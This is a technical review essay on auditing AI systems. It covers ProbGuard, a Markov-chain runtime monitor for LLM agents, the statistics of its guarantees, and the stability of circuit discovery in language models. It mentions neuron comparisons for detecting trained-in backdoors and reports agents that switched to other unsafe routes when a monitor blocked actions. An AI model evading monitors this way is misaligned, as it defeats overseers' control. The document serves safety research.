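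Auditors can also look for changes in neurons without explaining everything the network does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) took models that had been deliberately trained to have hidden behaviors, including backdoors, and compared each neuron with the same neuron before that training. The differences helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors. The comparison requires the earlier version of the model, which outside auditors may not have.

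## A Markov chain that predicts when an agent will become unsafe

An agent's behavior unfolds over many steps, so it is harder to predict than a neuron's activation, which is one number at one position in a text. Many safety monitors for agents check each action against a list of rules, so they respond only when a violation has begun or is about to begin. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues; ASE software engineering conference, October 2026) describes a monitor that tries to warn earlier.

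ProbGuard's surrogate for the agent is a Markov chain, a model that moves between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot starts cooking dinner and then gets a second request, such as fetching a package from the porch. The safety rule is that the robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

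### From recorded runs to a warning

ProbGuard reduces each moment of a run to the answers to a few yes/no questions, called predicates. The stove rule needs three predicates, which ask whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for longer than the limit. The list of answers is the chain's state, so n predicates give at most 2ⁿ states, and ProbGuard leaves out impossible combinations. Moments with the same answers become one state, even if the user's request or the agent's earlier actions were different.

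The program then counts the moves between states in recorded runs, or traces, and turns the counts into probabilities:

P(i → j) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the total number of moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of states that could follow i. In the paper's example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turns it on in the next step with probability 31/184, or about 17%. Wang and colleagues set the constant α to 1, which is known as Laplace smoothing. Without smoothing, any move that never occurred in the traces would get a probability of zero.

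A program called a model checker computes the probability of staying safe from each state. ProbGuard uses PRISM, which other researchers have used to check plans written by language models, according to *AgentGuard* (2025). The calculation amounts to solving a set of linear equations. For example, suppose that an agent in the kitchen with the stove on finishes cooking and turns it off with probability 0.8, and walks out with probability 0.2. Once outside, it comes back in time with probability 0.7 and stays away too long with probability 0.3. If u is the chance of an eventual violation from the kitchen and w is the chance from outside, then:

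u = 0.2w

w = 0.7u + 0.3

The solution is u ≈ 0.07 and w ≈ 0.35, so the probability of staying safe is 0.93 in the kitchen and 0.65 outside. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ. At θ = 0.9 it would intervene as soon as the agent left the kitchen, and at θ = 0.5 it would not intervene before the violation. ProbGuard can halt the agent or add to the agent's prompt a warning with the rule, the current state and the risky move.

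### Results in simulated homes and traffic

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on household tasks from a safety benchmark, with GPT-4o mini as the agent's language model. They fitted each task's chain to 30 traces.

| Setting | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Completed runs if halting were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Halt below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 42.6% |
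| Halt below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 31.2% |
| Halt below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 7.6% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 3.8% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 20.6% |

Without the monitor, the two shares add up to 100%, so each run apparently counted as either unsafe or completed. The strictest halting prevented about 38 unsafe runs in every 100, but it also stopped 49 that would have been completed. The last column gives a baseline, the completion rate that would remain if someone halted runs at random until the unsafe rate was equally low. The chain beats this baseline in every row, so its probabilities contain information about which runs will become unsafe, though its advantage is modest at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5.

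Warning the agent worked much better than halting it, because a warned agent can turn off the stove and carry on. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the chain, because the experiment never gave the agent the same warning without basing it on a prediction.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites the 65% reduction in unsafe behavior from these warnings as evidence that runtime monitoring can work. It also rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. In another study it cites, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents switched to other unsafe routes, so in most settings they still completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation.

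The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. ProbGuard gave some warning before every violation in seven scenarios. Wang and colleagues also ran it on safe drives to count false alarms.

| Threshold | False alarms on safe drives | Longest average warning | Shortest average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 15.84 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
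| 0.5 | 75% | 23.02 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 0.7 | 100% | 38.66 seconds | 0.77 seconds |

The 38.66-second warning is of little use, since at that threshold the alarm also went off on every safe drive. At a threshold of 0.3, the only one without false alarms, three of the seven scenarios had less than a second of warning.

False alarms can occur even when the chain's probabilities are correct. If the true chance of staying safe at some moment is 60%, then 60% of the drives that reach it will set off an alarm at 0.7 and still end safely. But if the probabilities are correct, more than 30% of all drives with an alarm at 0.7 should end in a violation. Checking this requires safe and unsafe drives in their natural proportions, and the false-alarm test used only safe ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the strictness of the higher thresholds and partly to estimation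 error. A chain that gives safe and dangerous situations the same middling probability would also produce false alarms.

### Where the probabilities come from

In the household tests, the agent ran at temperature zero, so the same context should lead to the same action, apart from small numerical effects on the server. When the chain gives a 35% chance of a violation, the agent's own randomness can therefore explain little of that uncertainty.

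The environment is another possible source. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) describes the simulated homes, in which a scripted controller translates each of 17 high-level actions into a sequence of simple commands and checks, for example, whether an object is within reach. Such a script is unlikely to add much randomness. Runs can also start differently, because ProbGuard's learning procedure draws a new input for each one by default. The remaining sources are the merging of different situations into one state and the error from fitting the chain to only 30 traces.

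Merging alone can produce a probability of 50% for an agent with no randomness. Suppose the phone rings at step 1 in half of the runs, and the agent turns on the stove at step 2 in every run. If the phone rang, the agent walks out at step 3 and leaves the stove on, which always leads to a violation. Otherwise it turns the stove off at step 3. The predicates cover the stove, the kitchen and the time away, but not the phone, so all runs are in the same state after step 2, and the chain gives a 50% chance of a violation.

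No threshold makes this monitor useful. At 0.3 it never raises an alarm before the agent walks out, and at 0.7 it raises one in every run, including the half that were safe. The driving monitor did better. At 0.3 it gave at least a brief warning before every violation and raised no false alarms, but a merged state would push its results in the same direction as this monitor's.

Before step 1, the 50% fairly describes the agent and its household together, because nobody knows whether the phone will ring. After step 1, it reflects the surrogate's ignorance, because the call has already happened and the monitor could have recorded it. ProbGuard takes its predicates from the safety rule, and the stove rule doesn't mention phones. The chain therefore tracks the conditions that define the danger, but it may omit events that cause it, such as the phone call.

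An auditor can reveal the problem by saving the agent's full context and the simulator's state at several moments when the chain gives 50%, then running the agent several times from each. In the phone example, the outcome differs between saved moments but is the same every time the agent is run from a given one. The variance within histories is zero and the variance between them is 0.25, so all of the uncertainty comes from the merged state. A real agent would probably show both kinds of variance.

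Having few traces adds estimation error, and smoothing affects whether the chain overestimates or underestimates risk. If a state occurs once in each of 30 traces, has three possible successors and has never led straight to a violation, smoothing still gives that move a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. A task that passes through four such states then has an estimated probability of (32/33)⁴, or 0.88, of staying safe, which is low enough to set off the alarm at 0.9 even though nobody has seen a violation. Without smoothing, the chain can underestimate risk. A move with a true probability of 2% has about a 55% chance of never occurring in 30 visits, and the chain would then give it a probability of zero.

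### How many traces the guarantee requires

Wang and colleagues give a guarantee for learned chains that builds on *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020). PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chain's probability for a property, such as never becoming unsafe, is within ε of the true one. ProbGuard's analysis uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so if people repeatedly collected new traces and fitted a chain to them, at least 95% of the chains should give a probability within ten percentage points of the true one.

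The cheaper version of the guarantee covers the chance of failure from the start of a run and uses plain counts without smoothing. If a share p̂ of the traces ends in failure, the required number of traces is:

n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) [1/4 − (|1/2 − p̂| − 2ε/3)²]

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to at most 185 traces, and to 46 if none of them fails, so 30 traces are too few even in the easiest case. In the hardest case, the same formula gives an accuracy of only about ±0.25 for 30 traces, which is wider than the gap between neighboring thresholds in the tests. Wang and colleagues say the driving scenarios require 185 to 1,016 traces. They say they deliberately chose a small budget to test whether the monitor was useful with realistic amounts of data.

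Even with 185 traces, this version is not enough for a monitor, which needs the risk at every step of a run. Bazille and colleagues prove that the learned chain's probability of failure from the start equals the share of traces that failed. The equality follows from counting how often the traces enter and leave each state, so it holds however badly the states are merged. In the phone example, half of all runs fail, and the chain correctly gives 50% at the start. But once the phone has rung, the chain still gives 50% when the true risk is 100%.

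Bazille and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee, which covers later states and every property that a logic called CTL can express. This guarantee requires smoothing and knowledge of which moves are possible. It also requires many more visits to each state, because small errors in the estimated probabilities of single moves can lead to large errors over a long run. Suppose a system leaves a waiting state for success or failure with a true probability of 0.001 each per step, so its chance of eventual failure is 50%. If a modeler estimates 0.0015 for success and 0.0005 for failure, each estimate is off by only 0.0005, but the estimated chance of eventual failure is 25%.

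The conditioning number, B, measures this amplification, and the required number of visits grows with its square. For the household chains, B ranged from 1 to 481, and the guarantee required between 530 and about 100,000 traces. The driving chains stay in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, which gives a B of 10 to 100 million, so Wang and colleagues dropped the stronger guarantee for driving and used plain counts.

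ProbGuard's smoothing constant, which is 1, also differs from the one in the theorem. Bazille and colleagues calculate theirs from the data, so that smoothing adds at most a tenth of the allowed statistical error. For a state with 30 visits and three possible successors, the most common of which followed 20 times, their formula gives 0.05 for a statistical error of 0.1, a twentieth of ProbGuard's value. The difference shrinks with more data, because the formula's value grows with the number of visits and reaches 1 after about 600 visits.

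All of these results assume that the system is a Markov chain on the chosen states. If it isn't, more traces bring the chain's probabilities closer to an average over the histories that occur in those traces. In the phone example, a million traces would give a very precise estimate of 50%. Wang and colleagues write that their guarantees "do not cover misspecification caused by an inadequate abstraction".

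### Memory that looks like randomness

The phone example is a case of a general result. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, consider an observer who sees a long sequence of symbols and wants to know how random its source is. Let H(L) be the entropy, in bits, of blocks of L consecutive symbols:

H(L) = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b)

The sum runs over all possible blocks b of length L. As L grows, H(L)/L approaches the entropy rate h, which is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains for an observer who knows the whole past. The excess entropy E is what is left of H(L) after subtracting h for each symbol:

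E = lim [H(L) − hL] as L → ∞

E also equals the number of bits of information that the past provides about the future, so it measures one kind of memory in the source. When L is large enough that H(L) has settled to E + hL, dividing by L gives:

H(L)/L − h = E/L

An observer who uses H(L)/L to measure randomness therefore overestimates it by E/L bits per symbol, because the observer mistakes the E bits of memory for randomness spread over the L symbols of the block.

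Crutchfield and Feldman illustrate this with a sequence that repeats the same 16 symbols forever:

1010111011101110

Anyone who knows the current position in the cycle can predict every later symbol, so h is 0. A block of 16 symbols can start at any of 16 equally likely positions, each producing a different block, so H(16) and E are both log₂ 16 = 4 bits. H(16)/16 is 0.25 bits per symbol, although the sequence has no randomness. The 4 bits measure the observer's uncertainty about where in the cycle the block begins.

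A better estimate is H(L) − H(L − 1), the average uncertainty about a symbol when the observer remembers the L − 1 symbols before it. At L = 16 this is already 0. A Markov chain whose state is the current symbol corresponds to L = 2, where the estimate is much worse. A 1 is followed by a 0 in 5 of 11 cases, so the chain assigns a 45% chance to a 0 after every 1.

| Earlier symbols remembered | Apparent randomness (bits per symbol) |
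|---|---|
| 0 | 0.896 |
| 1 | 0.683 |
| 2 | 0.678 |
| 3 | 0.303 |
| 11 | 0.125 |
| 12 or more | 0 |

The apparent randomness, summed over memory lengths 0 to 11, is 4 bits, which is E again. We can't simply subtract E/L from ProbGuard's uncertainty, because an agent's E is unknown and the formula assumes a source whose statistics stay the same over time, whereas a household task has a beginning and an end. But the error is in the same direction, because leaving out relevant history can only make the next step look more random on average.

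*Synchronizing to the Environment* (2001), a shorter paper by Crutchfield and Feldman, applies the result to an agent that builds a model of its surroundings. It calls E the "cost of amnesia" because an agent that suddenly loses track of its environment becomes E bits more uncertain. In ProbGuard, the monitor observes the agent instead, and at every step it loses all information about the agent except the answers to a few yes/no questions.

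Both papers also state a converse, which the longer one proves. An observer who assumes that the source has a fixed memory E, and that the block is long enough to reveal all of it, will estimate the randomness as [H(L) − E]/L. If the block is too short, this estimate is too low and the source looks more predictable than it is. For example, a fair coin has no memory and an entropy of 1 bit per toss, so H(16) is 16 bits. An observer who wrongly assumed 4 bits of memory would get (16 − 4)/16 = 0.75 bits per toss. Crutchfield and Feldman compare this mistake to overfitting, in which a model that is too large for the data finds structure that isn't there.

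### Giving the chain more memory

An obvious fix is to split states by their history, so that "stove on, after a phone call" and "stove on, no phone call" become different states. ProbGuard already does this in a limited way. The stove rule's third predicate, whether the agent has been away too long, records something about the past. For traffic laws with a deadline, such as driving off within ten seconds of a green light if the road is clear, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state, but the probabilities of the car's next move still depend only on the original predicates. A car that has waited nine seconds because of a fault would therefore get the same chance of moving next as one whose light has just turned green.

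In the phone example, the chain needs either a predicate for "the phone is ringing" and a memory of two steps, or a single predicate for "the phone rang recently". To add either predicate, someone must first suspect that the phone matters. Remembering more of the existing predicates doesn't help, because the stove was off and then on in every run, so the histories look the same whether or not the phone rang. Adding only the predicate for "the phone is ringing" isn't enough either, because the ringing has stopped by the time the agent decides.

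Longer histories also need more data. Three predicates give up to 8 states, 64 histories of two steps and 512 histories of three. Thirty traces of ten moves contain only 300 moves in total, so many histories would occur once or never. With plain counts, the move that followed a history seen only once would look certain, which is the false predictability that Crutchfield and Feldman describe. ProbGuard's smoothing prevents this, but the resulting estimates give little information. If a history occurred once and eight moves could follow it, the observed move gets a probability of 2/9 and each of the others gets 1/9.

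An analyst can test whether the chain needs more memory by comparing runs that are in the same state now but were in different states one step earlier. If their next moves differ more than chance would explain, the Markov assumption fails. The analyst can also calculate the apparent randomness for longer and longer memories, as in the table, and look for the point where it stops falling, but could stop too early. In the 16-symbol sequence, going from one remembered symbol to two reduces the apparent randomness only from 0.683 to 0.678 bits, but adding a third cuts it by more than half.

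These tests have little power with 30 traces. If 15 traces came from one previous state and 15 from another, and 40% of the first group and 60% of the second led to a violation, the difference could easily be chance. The tests also can't detect a cause that the predicates leave out. If the phone rings at random, the sequence of stove and kitchen states is statistically identical to that of an agent that tosses a coin at step 3, so the chain would pass any test that used only those states, however many traces the analyst had. Rerunning the agent from saved moments would still separate the two agents, because only the coin-tossing one would sometimes act differently from the same moment.

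### Intervals instead of single probabilities

Another fix is to replace each transition probability with an interval. *Formal Verification of Unknown Stochastic Systems via Non-parametric Estimation* (2024) gives a standard definition, in which each transition's probability has a lower and an upper bound. For each state, the lower bounds must add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, so that at least one valid set of probabilities fits between them. The definition also allows a choice of actions in each state. If each state has only one action, the model is an interval Markov chain.

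The intervals can come from the same counts ProbGuard uses. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes the usual method, which calculates a confidence interval for each move and divides the permitted error δ among them. The true chain then lies within the intervals with probability at least 1 − δ. A model checker can search the intervals for the worst case, which gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) describes a similar calculation that produces a confidence interval for the final property.

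Intervals suit 30 traces better than smoothing because they show an operator how little the traces rule out. If a move never occurred in 30 visits, its 95% interval runs from 0 to about 12%, or to about 20% if the chain has 20 possible moves and the permitted error is split among them. Intervals that include zero make some checks harder, because the move may or may not exist. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds that checking complex rules then resembles solving a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities. Standard methods still work for a simple rule, such as never reaching an unsafe state.

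However, confidence intervals calculated from counts cover only estimation error. In the phone example, if 15 of 30 runs lead to a violation, the 95% interval for that move is 31% to 69%. With 1,500 of 3,000, it is 48% to 52%. The true chance in every run is either 0 or 100%, which is outside both intervals, so more data only makes the wrong answer look more certain. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) has the same limit. It sorts its data into bins before calculating confidence intervals, so its intervals cover the sampling error in each bin's average rate but not the differences between situations within a bin.

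The intervals have to be wider to cover merged states. *Abstract Interpretation for Probabilistic Termination of Biological Systems* (2009) merges the states of a detailed model and notes that the tightest safe interval for a move runs from its lowest to its highest probability among the merged states. In the phone example, that interval is 0 to 100%. It is correct but useless for deciding when to intervene, though the operator could at least see from it that the state needs splitting.

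The lowest and highest probabilities are easy to find only if the detailed model is already known. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues, 2018) starts from a large known chain and uses intervals to build a smaller one, with less error per step than an ordinary chain of the same size. *Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds* (2026) also merges the states of a known chain according to predicates, and bounds the error this causes in the probability of reaching a given state. It calculates the merged probabilities as if every original state in a group were equally likely. ProbGuard in effect weights the states by how often they occurred in the traces, so its 50% depends on how often the phone rang during data collection. In a home where the phone rings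 before nine dinners out of ten, the chain would be wrong even on average.

No one has a detailed chain for a language-model agent, but replicates can partly substitute for one. An auditor can save many moments that fall into the same state, rerun the agent from each moment enough times that sampling error doesn't inflate the range of failure rates, and widen the interval to cover that range. The interval accounts only for the histories that the auditor saved, so it would still be too narrow if none of them included a phone call.

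## Importance scores for parts of a network

ProbGuard's Markov chain gives the same probability to all situations that share a state, which can hide differences between them. Circuit discovery, which looks for the parts of a network that produce a behavior, can hide differences between prompts in the same way, because it gives each part one importance score for a whole set of prompts.

A language model consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process it at each token. Researchers draw these components as a graph, with an edge wherever one component takes another's output as input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by this count. A circuit is a small set of edges meant to account for one behavior.

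### Exact scores and shortcuts

A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Anna and Tom got home, Tom handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". To score an edge, a researcher also writes a corrupted prompt, for example one with other names, and records the signal that the edge carries when the model reads it. The researcher then runs the original prompt again with that one signal swapped in. The change in the output is the edge's exact causal-mediation score:

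S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here x is the original prompt, x′ the corrupted one, and Mₑ the signal on edge e. Y is a measure of the output, such as the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom". If the swap lowers Y from 3 to 1, the score is −2. The researcher averages each edge's score over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages.

Exact scores take two forward passes per edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million passes for GPT-2 small and 100 prompts. Most studies therefore use edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in the signal by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a small change:

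S(e, x, x′) ≈ [Mₑ(x′) − Mₑ(x)] · ∇Y(x)

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every edge. But EAP assumes that the output changes at a constant rate however much the signal changes. Suppose the output equals the signal until the signal reaches 1 and then stays at 1, and the swap lowers the signal from 2 to 0. The exact score is −1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives 0.

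A refinement called EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over several steps between the original and the corrupted state. In the example, the slope is 0 for half the way and 1 for the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × (−2) = −1, which is correct. One version takes its steps between the two inputs, and another takes them between the two sets of activations. A variant that needs less compute averages the gradient at only the two end points. All of these methods remain approximations in a real network, because the steps change many signals at once.

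### How much the scores vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examine how stable circuit discovery is when treated as a statistical estimate. They computed exact scores for the edges of GPT-2 small on each prompt from two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than, which requires the model to name a year later than one in the prompt. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's exact scores was typically about half their mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

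Méloux and colleagues attribute the variation in exact scores to the mechanism and the extra variation to approximation noise. But EAP gives the same score every time for the same pair of prompts, so this "noise" is not random either. More prompts won't necessarily remove it, and an error that more prompts can't remove is misspecification. EAP's scores were generally smaller than the exact ones, and in the flat-slope example EAP would give 0 on a thousand similar prompts.

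An average can be reliable even when scores vary a lot between prompts. With 100 prompts, the average is accurate to about 5% if the standard deviation is half the mean, and to about 10% if it equals the mean. The circuit can still change a lot, because each edge is either kept or dropped, and a small shift in the average can push an edge near the cut-off across it.

### How much the circuits vary

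To measure the effect on circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, as Ahn and colleagues had for local linear explanations, and repeated the whole procedure with EAP-IG on 100 resampled datasets. They also tried new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, and the models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

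The overlap between two circuits was measured by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

| Task and model | Overlap, resampled | Overlap, new data | Overlap, paraphrased | Error, resampled | Error, new data | Error, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
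| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 | – |
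| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | – |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. Only GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement passes, and in the paper's comparison of settings that circuit usually had a single edge. Llama's low overlap is also partly due to the small size of its circuits. Its IOI circuits had around seven edges, and with seven edges, replacing just one lowers the overlap to 6/8, or 0.75.

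The averages at the bottom of the table are not all comparable, because nobody paraphrased the agreement prompts. Without that task, the average error on new datasets is 0.16, about the same as the average for paraphrasing. Resampling changed the circuits more than new data did, which is odd because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate the variation between new datasets of the same size. The new datasets may have been larger or more uniform.

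A more basic problem is that some of these circuits don't reproduce the model's behavior. Llama's agreement circuits give a different answer from the full model on about three quarters of the prompts, so we can learn little about how the model works from whether two such circuits overlap.

The circuit also depended on the choice of settings. On Greater-Than, seven combinations of settings for Llama Instruct produced circuits whose overlap with the most typical one was as low as 0.086, yet six of the seven had errors of 0.19 or 0.20. Either quite different circuits work equally well, or the error barely depends on which edges a circuit contains. The IOI results suggest the second explanation, since five circuits with 3 to 12 edges all had an error of 0.69.

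Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for GPT-2 small and obtained 330 circuits. Together, these used only 464 of the 32,491 edges, and the most common edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, so the results are far from arbitrary. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so circuits that share a stable core can look unstable when their other edges vary.

A final experiment corrupted prompts by adding varying amounts of random noise to the model's internal representation of each token. The circuits changed with the noise level, most erratically near 0.2. Some of this change is legitimate, because different components may matter after small and large disturbances.

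### What "intrinsic" means here

The paper calls the variation in exact scores "intrinsic" and describes an edge's causal effect as a volatile random variable. This wording could mislead a reader into thinking that the network itself behaves randomly. An edge's score for one pair of prompts is a fixed number, apart from rounding. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) states that fixing the input and the intervention also fixes the activations and the output. Ankenman and colleagues had used "intrinsic" for the noise between repeated runs of a simulation, which exact scores do not have.

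All of the variation therefore lies between inputs. An average score per edge is a surrogate that ignores the prompt, and a surrogate that took the prompt into account might predict the score. Suppose two edges, A and B, each contribute either 1.5 or 0.5 to the output, depending on the prompt. In one network, both contribute 1.5 on half of the prompts and 0.5 on the other half. In a second network, A contributes 1.5 and B contributes 0.5 on half of the prompts, and the values are swapped on the other half. Each edge has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both networks, so the averages and the spread that Méloux and colleagues report would be identical. But the first network has a single mechanism that varies in strength, while the second shifts between two routes.

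Averaging can merge largely unrelated routes. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding (recalling which object is in which box). They scored a circuit's faithfulness as the share of the full model's performance that it recovers, where 0 means no better than switching off every edge. Circuits found on one task failed on the other, but a circuit found on an equal mixture did well on both.

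| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit from addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Circuit from entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Circuit from the mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit shared 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both. A highly faithful circuit is therefore not necessarily a single mechanism.

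An uneven mixture is more dangerous. Suppose a model complies with harmful requests through one route on 98% of prompts and through another on 2%. An edge that contributes 1 on the rare prompts and nothing elsewhere has an average contribution of 0.02, so most cut-offs would drop it. The resulting circuit would still explain 98% of the behavior, but a developer who disabled that circuit to stop the model from complying would leave the rare route working.

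### One variable mechanism or several stable ones

Finding different circuits does not establish that the mechanisms differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later A B C, and has to produce D. They extracted separate circuits for rare and common words. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency shared 37% of their edges, compared with 39% for repeated extractions at the same frequency, so most of the difference came from the extraction.

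Circuits found at one frequency also worked on words from other frequencies. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found at every frequency and added those found at only one. This raised accuracy at other frequencies by 81–97% as much as at the frequency the added edges came from. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost when they kept only the edges common to all five.

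To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt or recall one from a memorized table. In six models, disabling attention heads impaired only copying and disabling feed-forward blocks impaired only recall, which confirmed that the two rules used separate routes. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions under the same rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other.

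Rai and colleagues wrote variants of ordinary tasks, such as IOI with two or three people, and tested whether each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in 136 pairs. Both circuits did in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Those 7 pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, since a one-way failure can mean that one circuit contains the other. In the copying task, for example, rare-word circuits were larger than common-word circuits, and they worked better on common words than common-word circuits did on rare words.

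Several kinds of evidence can distinguish the two possibilities:

| Test | One mechanism of varying strength | Several stable mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Compare edges' scores prompt by prompt | Scores rise and fall together | Some edges matter more where others matter less |
| Try a circuit from one group of prompts on another | It works about as well as that group's own circuit | It fails, in both directions |
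| Disable the edges specific to one group | Little effect, or the same effect everywhere | The behavior fails mainly in that group |
| Swap internal states between groups | The model gives the answer that belongs to the new state | The swap often fails |

An algorithm that clusters prompts by their scores will produce clusters from any data, so its clusters need to be compared with random groups. When Rai and colleagues made this comparison, their clusters kept the variants apart in all 7 of the clearest pairs, and in 4 of those pairs the clusters' circuits clearly covered different variants. Random groups showed a boundary in 2. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than chance.

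The circuit tests work only if the researcher switches off every edge outside the circuit. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in the copying task and would hide most failures. Swapping internal states can also mislead. Swaps at late layers succeeded at least 94% of the time in the four larger Pythia models, but the model may already have computed the answer by then. If so, the success is stronger evidence of a common format for answers than of a common way of reaching them.

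A model can use the same components for different purposes on different prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt from a single forward pass. The circuits formed clusters that depended on name order in GPT-2 and on smaller wording changes in Pythia. The same attention heads received systematically different signals across clusters, so comparing circuits only by which heads they contain would miss this difference.

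### More than one correct circuit

Even unlimited data may not single out one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly. Each of these could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

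Sampling error can't explain this, because the search covered all the candidates. The 85 circuits all predict the same behavior on the inputs tested, but they describe different ways the network could produce it. The difference matters once someone edits the network or gives it an unfamiliar input. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* leaves open whether an explanation has to be unique, and considers the view that it only needs to predict the network's behavior or help people control it. The 2026 variance analysis notes that unstable circuits are consistent with this kind of ambiguity but don't prove it, since limited data and approximation error also make circuits unstable.

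### Two analysts, two statements

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, considers the consequences of using a circuit as official evidence. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how the systems work. Two competent analysts with the same model and software might choose different but defensible settings and so file different statements.

The August 2026 study used GPT-2 small on IOI. It varied seven choices, including how to corrupt prompts, which edge-scoring formula to use and how to evaluate a circuit. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Mahale committed to the analysis plan before the main run. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold.

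The flip rate, the probability that two of these combinations lead to different statements, was 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41% of the combinations, attributed the behavior to many components in early layers, and the second most common, with 28%, to a few components in late layers. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, reduced the flip rate to 59.4%. Leaving size out of the statement and comparing only circuits of equal size reduced it to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same sizes gave 38.2%, so the real circuits carry some information about where the behavior is.

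Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, lowered the flip rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. A bootstrap over prompts, as in the variance analysis, would therefore have missed nearly all of this disagreement. The network was the same in all 15,840 combinations, so none of the disagreement comes from the network's own randomness.

Mahale considers the objection that the circuits may be equivalent, as they were in the copying task. If so, the flip rate would only reflect which of several interchangeable circuits an analyst happened to find. Mahale tests this with Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two circuits agree, beyond chance, on which examples they get right. Kappa was 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but almost entirely because their accuracy was similar.

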